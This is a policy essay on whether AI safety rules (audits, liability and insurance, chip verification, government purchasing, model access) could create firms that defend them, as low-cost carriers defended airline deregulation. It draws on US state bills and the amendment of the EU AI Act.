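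The list of supporters is the best evidence of who lobbied for SB 813. Ten organisations backed the bill outright, including Eticas, which audits algorithms, and the company Meridian Governance. Most of the others were campaign groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The Business Software Alliance (2025) had opposed AB 1405 the previous summer.

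At least one auditing firm has registered support for a law that could bring it work, but advocacy groups did most of the campaigning. This is unsurprising, because firms that don't yet depend on a rule can't do much to pass it. Low-cost carriers played almost no part in passing the 1978 Act for the same reason. The real test of whether auditors will defend the rule will come if someone tries to repeal the Illinois audits after a few firms have earned income from them for several years.

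### Liability and insurance

A liability rule makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes. It can create work for insurers, who take on the risk for a premium, and for certifiers, who tell insurers how big the risk is.

Suppose a hospital company uses an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million claim. The expected annual loss is $500,000, and an insurer might charge $700,000 to cover it. If a certifier can show that a better-controlled agent has half the risk, the premium falls to $350,000. The company saves $350,000, so it would pay $100,000 for the certificate. Now suppose the legislature caps claims at $5 million. The premium for the original agent falls to $70,000 and the certificate saves only $35,000, so the certifier loses its customer even though the law doesn't mention certificates.

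The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines these businesses. According to a Schellman announcement, it offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, and its founders include people from Anthropic. Its standard, AIUC-1, has attracted established firms. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned certification under it after more than 900 tests for problems such as made-up answers and attempts to hijack the system with hidden instructions. AIUC is also working with the American accountants' professional body on a certificate for AI systems. The Journal of Accountancy reports that this certificate is being piloted and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

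No law required these customers to buy a certificate. They came mostly because businesses want some assurance before they give an AI agent access to their data. That makes AIUC's business more stable but gives it less reason to defend any particular law. It might benefit from stricter liability, but it might also survive without it. There is no public sign that AIUC or a large insurer has lobbied for AI liability rules.

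Insurers might even oppose these measures. An insurer that has already sold general policies to businesses could face claims for AI accidents that its premiums didn't account for, so it would prefer the legislature to limit liability, at least until those policies expire. Insurers also can't cover a disaster that would cost more than they own, so even a thriving market for insurance against mistakes by AI agents would do little about the catastrophic risks that most worry supporters of AI safety.

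Unlike audits, liability can make a safer product cheaper than a dangerous one. Suppose one developer's agent costs $80 a month to run and causes an average of $40 of harm to other people, while a rival's costs $100 and causes $5 of harm. Without liability, the dangerous agent is $20 cheaper. If each developer has to pay for the harm, the dangerous one costs $120 and the safer one $105. The safer developer now has a business because of the rule, as Southwest did because of deregulation, and the developer's customers would have no reason to want the rule repealed.

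Liability can create such firms only if courts can trace harm to the right product, which is often hard. California's law helps a little by letting courts consider an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, without treating it as proof either way. It is difficult to name a developer that would fail today if legislatures limited liability. Still, liability is the most direct way for a safety rule to create a firm that depends on it, as low-cost carriers depended on deregulation.

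### Security rules and chips that report their location

Security rules could require developers to protect their models from theft, or to watch for models that break into computer systems. The White House accord covers some of this, since its six signatories promised internal controls to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

Computer security companies are the obvious beneficiaries of AI safety rules, but they have plenty of other customers, such as banks and hospitals, that would still need protection from hackers if Congress dropped every rule about AI. A start-up that only made tools for monitoring frontier models would depend far more on such rules. Even so, developers have their own reasons to buy these tools, since having a model stolen is expensive.

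Chip verification could create a larger stake. Chipmakers would build AI chips that can report their location, or prove something about the work they are doing, so that a government can check that exported chips have not ended up in the wrong country. Suppose export controls close a foreign market worth $10 billion a year to ordinary chips but admit chips that report their location. A small chipmaker that develops the feature before the market leader might win 40 percent of that market, or $4 billion. If the government lifted the controls completely, the leader would enter the market and the small firm's share might fall to 10 percent. The small firm would then lose $3 billion a year in sales, which gives it a strong reason to lobby to keep the controls.

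This small chipmaker resembles a low-cost carrier because it sells chips rather than compliance. But its interest in the rule might not last. Once the market leader adds the same feature, the small firm gets about 10 percent with or without the rule, so it no longer has a reason to defend it. The leader, having paid to redesign its chips, might also prefer to export without the extra trouble.

All this is reasoning from incentives, without evidence that chipmakers or verification start-ups have lobbied to keep or extend such a rule. The lobbying disclosures of the smaller chip companies would be a good place to look for it.

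### Government purchasing

A government can demand evidence of safety from companies that want to sell it AI, without regulating anybody else. Some firms already make a business of providing similar evidence for ordinary computing. Schellman, for example, offers assessments for FedRAMP, the programme through which cloud companies get security approval to sell to federal agencies.

Suppliers that have passed a review may defend it more vigorously than the firms that carry it out. Imagine that ten AI companies each spend $2 million on a safety review and then share $300 million a year of government business. If the government dropped the review and 20 more companies competed for the same money, average sales would fall from $30 million to $10 million. The original ten would together lose $200 million a year in sales, far more than the reviewers would lose in fees. They would be defending the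 review because it kept competitors out, which was why the trunk carriers valued their route certificates.

Purchasing rules can support specialised businesses for a long time, as they have supported lawyers who challenge contract awards. But an administration can often change what it buys without Congress. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that the Biden administration relied heavily on purchasing guidance, voluntary commitments and reporting requirements, and that its main order on AI did not outlast the next administration's first week. A government customer may also want fewer safety limits. The same article says that the Department of Defense retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Suppliers that want the department's business might therefore ask for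 looser rules.

### Access to models

A rule that opened frontier models to outsiders would be the closest match to opening airline routes. Researchers might use it to test the models, and smaller firms might use it to build products on them.

Outside researchers currently depend on developers' goodwill. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, which the company could presumably withdraw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal safe harbours for outside evaluators who test a model in good faith. This protection could help small companies whose business is finding flaws. But most academics would keep their salaries if it disappeared, and they are scattered across many universities, so their interest in it is what Stigler would call diffuse.

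Small firms that build on other companies' models have much more at stake. A start-up with $30 million in revenue might sell a legal research tool that runs on a frontier model. If the model's developer launches its own legal tool, it could charge the start-up more, give it slower service or cut it off. A rule that guaranteed access on equal terms might be all that kept the start-up in business. The start-up's customers would also benefit from having more than one tool to choose from.

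Airlines had a very similar dispute over booking systems that listed their owners' flights first. According to the California committee, when Congress investigated American's system, the airline's president called this preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre" for building it. The government then regulated how such systems displayed flights, but dropped those rules in 2004, when airlines were already selling many tickets online. An access rule can lose its defenders if they find another way to reach their customers, and AI start-ups could do so by switching to models that anyone can download.

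Guaranteed access is also the measure with the weakest connection to safety. It would help outsiders find problems, but it would put powerful models in more hands and make it harder for a developer to withhold a dangerous one. A legislature could reduce this conflict by tying access to an audit. Any firm whose product passed an independent check could then buy access on the same terms as the developer's own products. Repealing the audit requirement would also end the right of access, so the small firms would have to defend both. None of the audit laws that states passed in 2026 seems to include a provision like this.

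### How the measures score

The table shows how each measure rates on the conditions from the airline case that depend most on firms and customers. The ratings are rough judgements, mostly based on incentives because few of these rules have been in force long enough to have a track record.

| Measure | Would some firms lose most of their business on repeal? | Do those firms exist now? | Would developers disagree about repeal? | Would the public notice a benefit early? |
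|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required audits | Specialist auditors would | A few | Yes, to some extent | Probably not |
| Liability and insurance | Certifiers and safer developers might | A few certifiers | Yes, if some products are much safer | Yes, people who win claims |
| Security and chip verification | A chipmaker with a head start might | Unclear | Yes, until rivals catch up | No |
| Government purchasing | Firms that sell mainly to government might | Yes | Yes, approved against unapproved | No |
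| Guaranteed access for small firms | Yes | Yes, many | Yes, sharply | Yes, through more choice |

Guaranteed access scores best and is the closest to deregulation because it opens a market. The other measures mostly add a cost or a check. This makes the airline case harder to copy, because the strongest defenders come from rules that let new firms sell something, and most proposals for AI safety don't try to do that.

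Liability ranks second in theory because it could favour safer products and because people who have suffered harm would see the benefit. But developers whose products are about equally risky would unite against it, since they would all save money if it were removed. Whether liability creates defenders depends on whether some developers become clearly safer than others, and on whether courts and insurers can tell.

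Audits have the most momentum and the clearest evidence of political activity, but the auditors likely to defend them need the law to require audits much more than they need the audits to be hard to pass. This is true even leaving aside the conflict of interest when the developer pays. Suppose each audit costs a developer $5 million and a bad result could delay a product worth $200 million to it. The developer has little reason to fight the fee but a strong reason to fight over what the audit covers. A likely compromise keeps the audits but makes them easier to pass, which many auditors could accept.

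The public benefit is also hard to see. A family knew when it had saved $120 on holiday flights, but nobody can point to an AI accident that an audit prevented. An auditor that found a serious flaw before release and published the finding would do more to win public support than a decade of clean reports. Auditors may not yet be able to find such flaws reliably. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

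### Building supporters on purpose

The best-known argument for creating such groups deliberately comes from climate policy. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments should support clean-energy industries first and put a price on carbon later. Subsidies and guaranteed prices help wind and solar companies grow. Those companies, their suppliers and their investors then have reason to support a carbon price, which raises the costs of their coal-burning rivals.

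Solar companies sell electricity, which people want whether or not there is a climate policy, so they resemble low-cost carriers more than auditors. A similar AI policy would begin by supporting firms that would sell more if unsafe AI became expensive. These firms might make more reliable agents, or tools for understanding what a model is doing. Liability or strict testing would come later, once the firms were large enough to argue for it.

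The states have followed roughly this order with verifiers. Virginia began with a study, Connecticut set up a pilot and California will designate qualified organisations, though Illinois went straight to a requirement. California's verifiers will get an official title but will have to find their own customers, whereas a solar company with a guaranteed price had income from the start.

Anthropic's June proposal comes closer to a subsidy. It suggested that the government fund evaluators, or arrange for developers to fund them jointly, and provide money for new organisations that want to become evaluators. The stated purpose was to increase the number of evaluators and keep them financially independent of any one developer. Pooled funding would also make evaluators much better defenders of the rule, because they would depend on it instead of on the companies it burdens. Suppose six developers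 each pay $5 million a year into a common fund that hires evaluators. An evaluator could annoy one developer without losing its income, but it would lose all of that income if Congress repealed the fund.

No prominent AI proposal seems to declare political durability as its aim. Fathom promotes verifiers as a way to keep up with fast-moving technology and earn public trust. Bommasani and colleagues warn of something related, that early choices about AI governance can create "enduring path dependencies", but they advise assessing risks early and building safety into those choices. They don't suggest creating an industry to protect the rules.

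There are reasons to be wary of trying to create such firms. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, agrees that AI safety lacks political leverage. Voters tell pollsters that they support safety rules but rank other issues far higher, neither party has adopted the cause, and many of the proposals are too costly to pass quietly. But Leicht warns against quick alliances, such as with established businesses that fear AI's effect on the labour market or environmentalists who oppose data centres. Supporters of AI safety would then be blamed for whatever those allies did, and would find it harder to change course later.

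Leicht is writing about enlisting groups that already exist, and a new industry of verifiers would have fewer old enemies than those groups do. It could still become a liability if developers could show that they were paying millions for reports nobody read, because the verifiers would then seem to be defending their fees. The attacks on evaluators' ties to effective altruism suggest that opponents would also ask who had set up the industry and why.

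Asterisk's article instead proposes that Congress write protections into statute and spread enforcement among several bodies, so that no single administration can disable the protections. Under a proposed AI whistleblower law, for example, an employee who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided the case within 180 days. A hostile department could delay the case but would find it hard to block it entirely. This approach needs no new industry, and it could protect a rule in its first few years, when dependent firms would still be too small to help.

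However, Congress can undo what it sets up by statute. The article's other main example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical experts and which the author would like to revive. Congress created the office in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Its reports were useful to legislators of both parties, but few firms, if any, would have lost business when it closed.

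## Where does the comparison between airlines and AI safety fail?

Airline deregulation removed restrictions, while most AI safety measures add duties. In Levine's account, the airlines were too divided to bring the old rules back. But AI developers that all face the same new duty could quite easily agree that they want it removed.

A safety rule doesn't have to hurt the companies it covers, though. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both spend money on safety, a safer product earns more, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are

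developer's profit = δ·r·β₀₁ − c₀·β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)·r·β₀₁ − c₁·(β₀₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the safety level the developer reaches, β₀₁ is the finished product's safety level, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work.

Suppose r is 10, the two companies split the revenue equally, and both cost figures are 1. Each company gets only half of what its safety work earns, so each stops too early. The developer raises safety to 2.5, the specialist adds another 2.5, and each makes a profit of 18.75. If a regulator requires the developer to reach 5 and the finished product to reach 10, each makes a profit of 25. Both would like to reach those levels without a regulator, but neither can trust the other to do its part.

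Suppose the regulator puts no duty on the developer and only requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 4, which is lower than the companies would have reached without a rule. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 4 anyway. The product becomes less safe, the developer's profit rises to 20 and the specialist's falls to 4. A badly placed rule can therefore divide the industry and still make its products less safe.

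The model assumes that customers pay more for safety. A hospital will pay more for a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay extra for an AI model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. For risks like that, a safety rule mostly adds costs for developers, so they have good reason to unite against it.

### What happened when governments cut AI rules back

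President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). President Trump revoked it hours after returning to office in January 2025. He had promised this during his campaign (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so anyone who wanted to save the order had plenty of warning. The decision drew praise from industry (The Washington Times, 2025), and there is little sign that any company that had invested in complying tried to prevent the revocation.

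The order had given outside firms little business to lose, because developers could test their own models and send the results to officials. Seven weeks before the revocation, Leicht warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that AI safety advocates had failed to protect the order from partisan politics. Leicht later noted that Democrats did little to defend the order or the AI Safety Institute that had grown out of it. One would expect this of a rule that no firms depended on, but it is a weak test, because a president can revoke an order no matter how many firms object.

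The European Union's AI Act is a better test, because it gave private testing firms a formal role. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Some of these systems need approval from a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has authorised. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

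*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed making the start date depend on when technical standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Commission did estimate that a later start would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year.

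Some testing firms had already spent money preparing. The certification company BSI (2026) told legislators that it was "already investing in AI expertise, procedures and technical capabilities", and that uncertainty about the dates would discourage such investment. It objected to an open-ended delay, though not to every delay, and asked for fixed dates.

BSI also opposed a separate proposal to move whole groups of products from the Act's direct control to each industry's own safety laws. So did the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, and DEKRA, best known for inspecting cars. In March 2026 they and seven other organisations, including the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, signed *Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter arguing that AI safety requirements would have to be written again for each industry, with no guarantee of when or whether this would happen.

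Testing firms worried more about exemptions than about delay, perhaps because an exemption could lose them more money. Suppose a firm expects to earn €2 million a year from checking AI in machinery. A one-year delay would cost it €2 million, and a ten-year exemption would cost it €20 million. A delay with no end date could cost as much as the exemption.

The table gives the main positions and the result.

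| | Postponing the high-risk duties | Moving products to industry-specific laws |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firms | BSI accepted a delay with fixed dates | Opposed |
| Main business groups | In favour, though they disagreed about the dates | In favour |
| Consumer and civil society groups | Opposed | Opposed |
| Result | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Machinery moved, most other products stayed |

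Negotiations broke down in April over how to treat industrial AI, then succeeded in May (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

So some firms that had invested in the rules did defend them, and the result was close to what they had asked for, though they may have done little to bring it about. Several business groups also wanted fixed dates. The German AI Association (2026), which welcomed the amendment as a whole, complained that companies could not plan around a start date that the Commission would trigger later. The law firm Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, resisted the wider exemptions for reasons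 that civil society groups had also raised.

Germany's testing firms had little success lobbying their own government. Their association, TÜV-Verband, sent papers to the Chancellery and several ministries in February and March, according to its *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in Germany's lobbying register. In April Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives that he would push to exempt industrial AI "where possible", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Manufacturers got their exemption for machinery. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, says in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the exemption will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Some of that money would presumably have gone to testing firms.

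Companies that had prepared to comply with the Act might also have defended it, because a delay helps rivals that waited. BEUC, a consumer organisation, argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the law would undermine the efforts of "responsible businesses". But no manufacturer or developer appears among the critics in Niestadt's survey of opinion, which isn't exhaustive. A company that has already paid to comply still faces yearly costs, and avoiding these may matter more to it than keeping its head start over rivals.

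### Benefits that nobody sees

Passengers can easily see low fares, but AI users can't easily see the accidents that a safety rule prevents. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the price of an AI subscription and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost each subscriber $10,000. The rule is worth $10 a year to each subscriber, five times its price. But there is a 99 percent chance that ten years would have passed without an accident even without the rule, in which case each subscriber would have paid $20 without avoiding any loss.

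Leicht similarly argued in 2024 that rules aimed at future risks impose costs long before they bring benefits. Warnings about those risks can also weaken the case for the rules. Some advocates who had stressed the danger of AI helping people make pathogens lost credibility when tests of the models of the time found only limited risk.

Public support for AI rules is nevertheless broad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany. In every country, the average response was at or near strong agreement that AI needs regulation. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether safety or innovation came first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put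 safety first had a 12-point advantage, meaning people chose them roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals that put innovation first 44 percent. Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety, and across the whole sample the preference did not differ between left and right.

That preference is clear but mild, and the survey did not ask people to give anything up for it or rank it against other concerns. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. But voters still give AI safety a low priority, and Leicht adds that related fears such as terrorism don't rank particularly high either. Opponents of the rules can appeal to things voters already care about, such as the economy.

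People's willingness to act also depends on the kind of harm. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On a scale where environmental damage scored 100, human extinction scored 14. The risks that most worry many supporters of AI safety therefore do little to motivate other people to act.

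The European amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, for example, also banned apps that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Köver reports that the ban became a priority after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of such images within days. Legislators tightened the rules on a harm people had already seen while delaying rules on harms that were still mostly hypothetical.

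Supporters of safety rules could respond by including something that people will notice. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Drivers would have a reason to defend a rule that required such a record, since the record could keep them from being blamed. But forklift accidents happen often enough for drivers to worry about them, while a record kept in case of a catastrophe would not win many supporters before one happened.

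### Rules that need an agency

Closing the CAB probably made airline deregulation harder to reverse, but AI safety rules need a working agency to approve auditors, update tests and punish companies that ignore the results. Opponents can weaken the rules by leaving that agency without money or staff.

Europe's difficulties began when many member states missed an August 2025 deadline to choose the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. The head of TIC Council, the testing firms' international association, told Euronews (2025) that until those authorities existed, governments could not authorise testing firms and the system could not fully work. The Commission then cited the delays as a reason to postpone the law. Governments had undermined the law by doing nothing, which is much easier than repealing it and gives the law's defenders no vote to fight over.

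An agency can also come to serve the companies it regulates, as the CAB did. AI regulators are especially exposed to this because they know less about the technology than the companies do. One worry is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments responding to 40 federal requests for views on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

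This is mildly reassuring about public comments. But the study counted what people cited, and did not measure whether officials did what businesses wanted. Companies can also influence regulators by funding research, meeting officials privately or controlling access to their models, none of which would appear in a count of citations.

Airline safety regulation is a better precedent here than the CAB's closure. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety powers after 1978, so an industry that got rid of one regulator has lived with another for decades. Airlines have a reason to accept it, because crashes make the news and frightened passengers stay at home. AI developers may not feel the same pressure in time, because AI, as Leicht puts it, "could go well up until it goes really badly".

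Leicht thinks advocates should have spent the first years of AI policy building and protecting institutions before asking for binding rules. A new institute that tests models puts little burden on developers, so few of them oppose it, and it gains expertise that regulators will need for later rules. But the American institute existed because of the order that Trump revoked, and it shared the order's political reputation. A founding statute and several years of guaranteed funding would have protected it better, though Congress can also cut off funding.

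### Auditors who defend their fees

Auditors depend more on audits being compulsory than on audits being strict. Southwest could keep its customers only by offering fares they liked, whereas an auditor can do so by writing favorable reports. The auditor also earns the same fee for using an old checklist that no longer catches dangerous models.

BSI's paper on the European amendment shows how hard it is to tell the two motives apart. The Commission had proposed that notified bodies should no longer examine the data used to train and test AI in certain products. BSI objected that bias and gaps in the data could then go unnoticed, which is a good argument. It also wanted testing firms to be guaranteed a role in checking general-purpose AI, rather than one at the Commission's discretion. And it asked for easier terms for itself, for example that firms already authorised to test medical devices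 should have to prove only their AI skills, not repeat the whole approval process.

Each of BSI's recommendations is defensible, but none would reduce its business. A testing firm would show concern for safety more convincingly if it asked a government to drop a profitable test because the test no longer worked.

Auditors have a more direct conflict of interest when developers choose and pay them. Suppose an auditor has six clients that each pay $5 million a year. A strict report would lose it one client, cutting its income from $30 million to $25 million. A lenient report would keep the client, but if the regulator found out, the auditor would lose its licence and all $30 million. The auditor would earn more on average by being lenient whenever the chance of getting caught was below one in six.

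A government could change these incentives in several ways:

- The regulator could assign auditors to developers and collect the fees itself, which would protect a strict auditor's income much as Anthropic's proposed joint funding would. But the regulator's own choice of auditor would become worth lobbying over, and with only two or three qualified firms it would not have much of a choice.
- The regulator could repeat a sample of audits. In the example, it would have to catch more than one lenient report in six, which requires staff as skilled as the auditors. It would also have to be willing to close an auditor that it might not be able to replace.
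- Auditors could earn a bonus for each serious flaw they find. They would look harder, but they would also have a reason to describe small flaws as serious ones.
- Each test on the official checklist could expire after two years unless the regulator showed that it still found problems. This would remove useless tests. It would also give developers a chance every two years to get rid of useful ones.

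Assigning auditors seems the most valuable of these, because it removes the reward for leniency and doesn't depend on catching anyone. It would not stop an auditor's employees from going easy on a developer that might later hire them. It also would not change auditors' shared interest in keeping audits compulsory.

### Rules that go out of date

Airlines had years to adapt to deregulation, and their product hardly changed in that time. A rule that let any fit airline fly from Chicago to Denver was as useful in 1995 as in 1980, and nobody had to revise it.

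AI regulation has not had that much time. The EU adopted its AI Act in May 2024 and amended it two years later, before the high-risk duties had started. The amended dates may still be too early for the firms that test products. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, expects that governments might be able to start authorising these firms for AI work in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve the firms and then test the products, and Team-NB doubts that this is enough. By August 2028 the firms could be applying requirements that legislators wrote more than four years earlier.

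The usual answer is to put the duty in the law and leave the methods to an agency. For example, Congress could require an independent check before release and let the agency revise the tests every few months. The revisions would keep the rule useful, but they would also make compliance harder for the firms that are supposed to defend it.

An airline could move its planes to another route, but an AI auditor may be unable to reuse what it buys for one test. Suppose an auditor spends $3 million on equipment and staff for a test that will earn $1 million a year. It needs the test to last three years to break even. If there is a 50 percent chance at the end of each year that the agency will replace the test, the auditor can expect only two years of income and would lose $1 million on average. It will probably not invest, or it will invest and then lobby against replacing the test.

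Governments can reduce the risk by paying auditors to develop new methods, or by requiring general skills instead of specific tests. A team that knows how to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models can adapt faster than one that has bought equipment for a single procedure. But general skills are harder to certify, and a vague requirement makes it easier for a developer to find an auditor who will do very little.

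### Small defenders and large opponents

Southwest grew to rival the largest airlines, but an auditor earns fees that its customers try to keep small. An auditor charging $5 million per audit would need a hundred audits to bring in $500 million, the revenue at which a developer comes under the Illinois law.

The gap in political spending is likely to be just as wide. If six developers together spent $30 million a year on audits, and the auditors put 5 percent of that into politics, the auditors would spend $1.5 million a year on politics. A political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, more than 80 times as much.

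Europe partly avoided this problem by giving the work to an existing industry. The TÜV companies and DEKRA had offices, lobbyists and good relations with ministries long before anyone regulated AI. They can also act together. TÜV Rheinland's entry of the same title (2026) in the lobbying register repeats part of the association's text word for word, even naming the TÜV-Verband as the organisation doing the lobbying. But like the big accounting firms, these companies would lose little if the AI work disappeared. They also lost on machinery, where German manufacturers opposed them.

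Divisions among AI developers over regulation could matter more than anything auditors can afford. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes the fund aligned with OpenAI. The gift is more than thirteen times what the auditors in the example could spend in a year. OpenAI has also backed some audit rules. But developers' support is less dependable than Southwest's, because an AI developer could usually stay in business without the rule and may change its mind once compliance becomes expensive.
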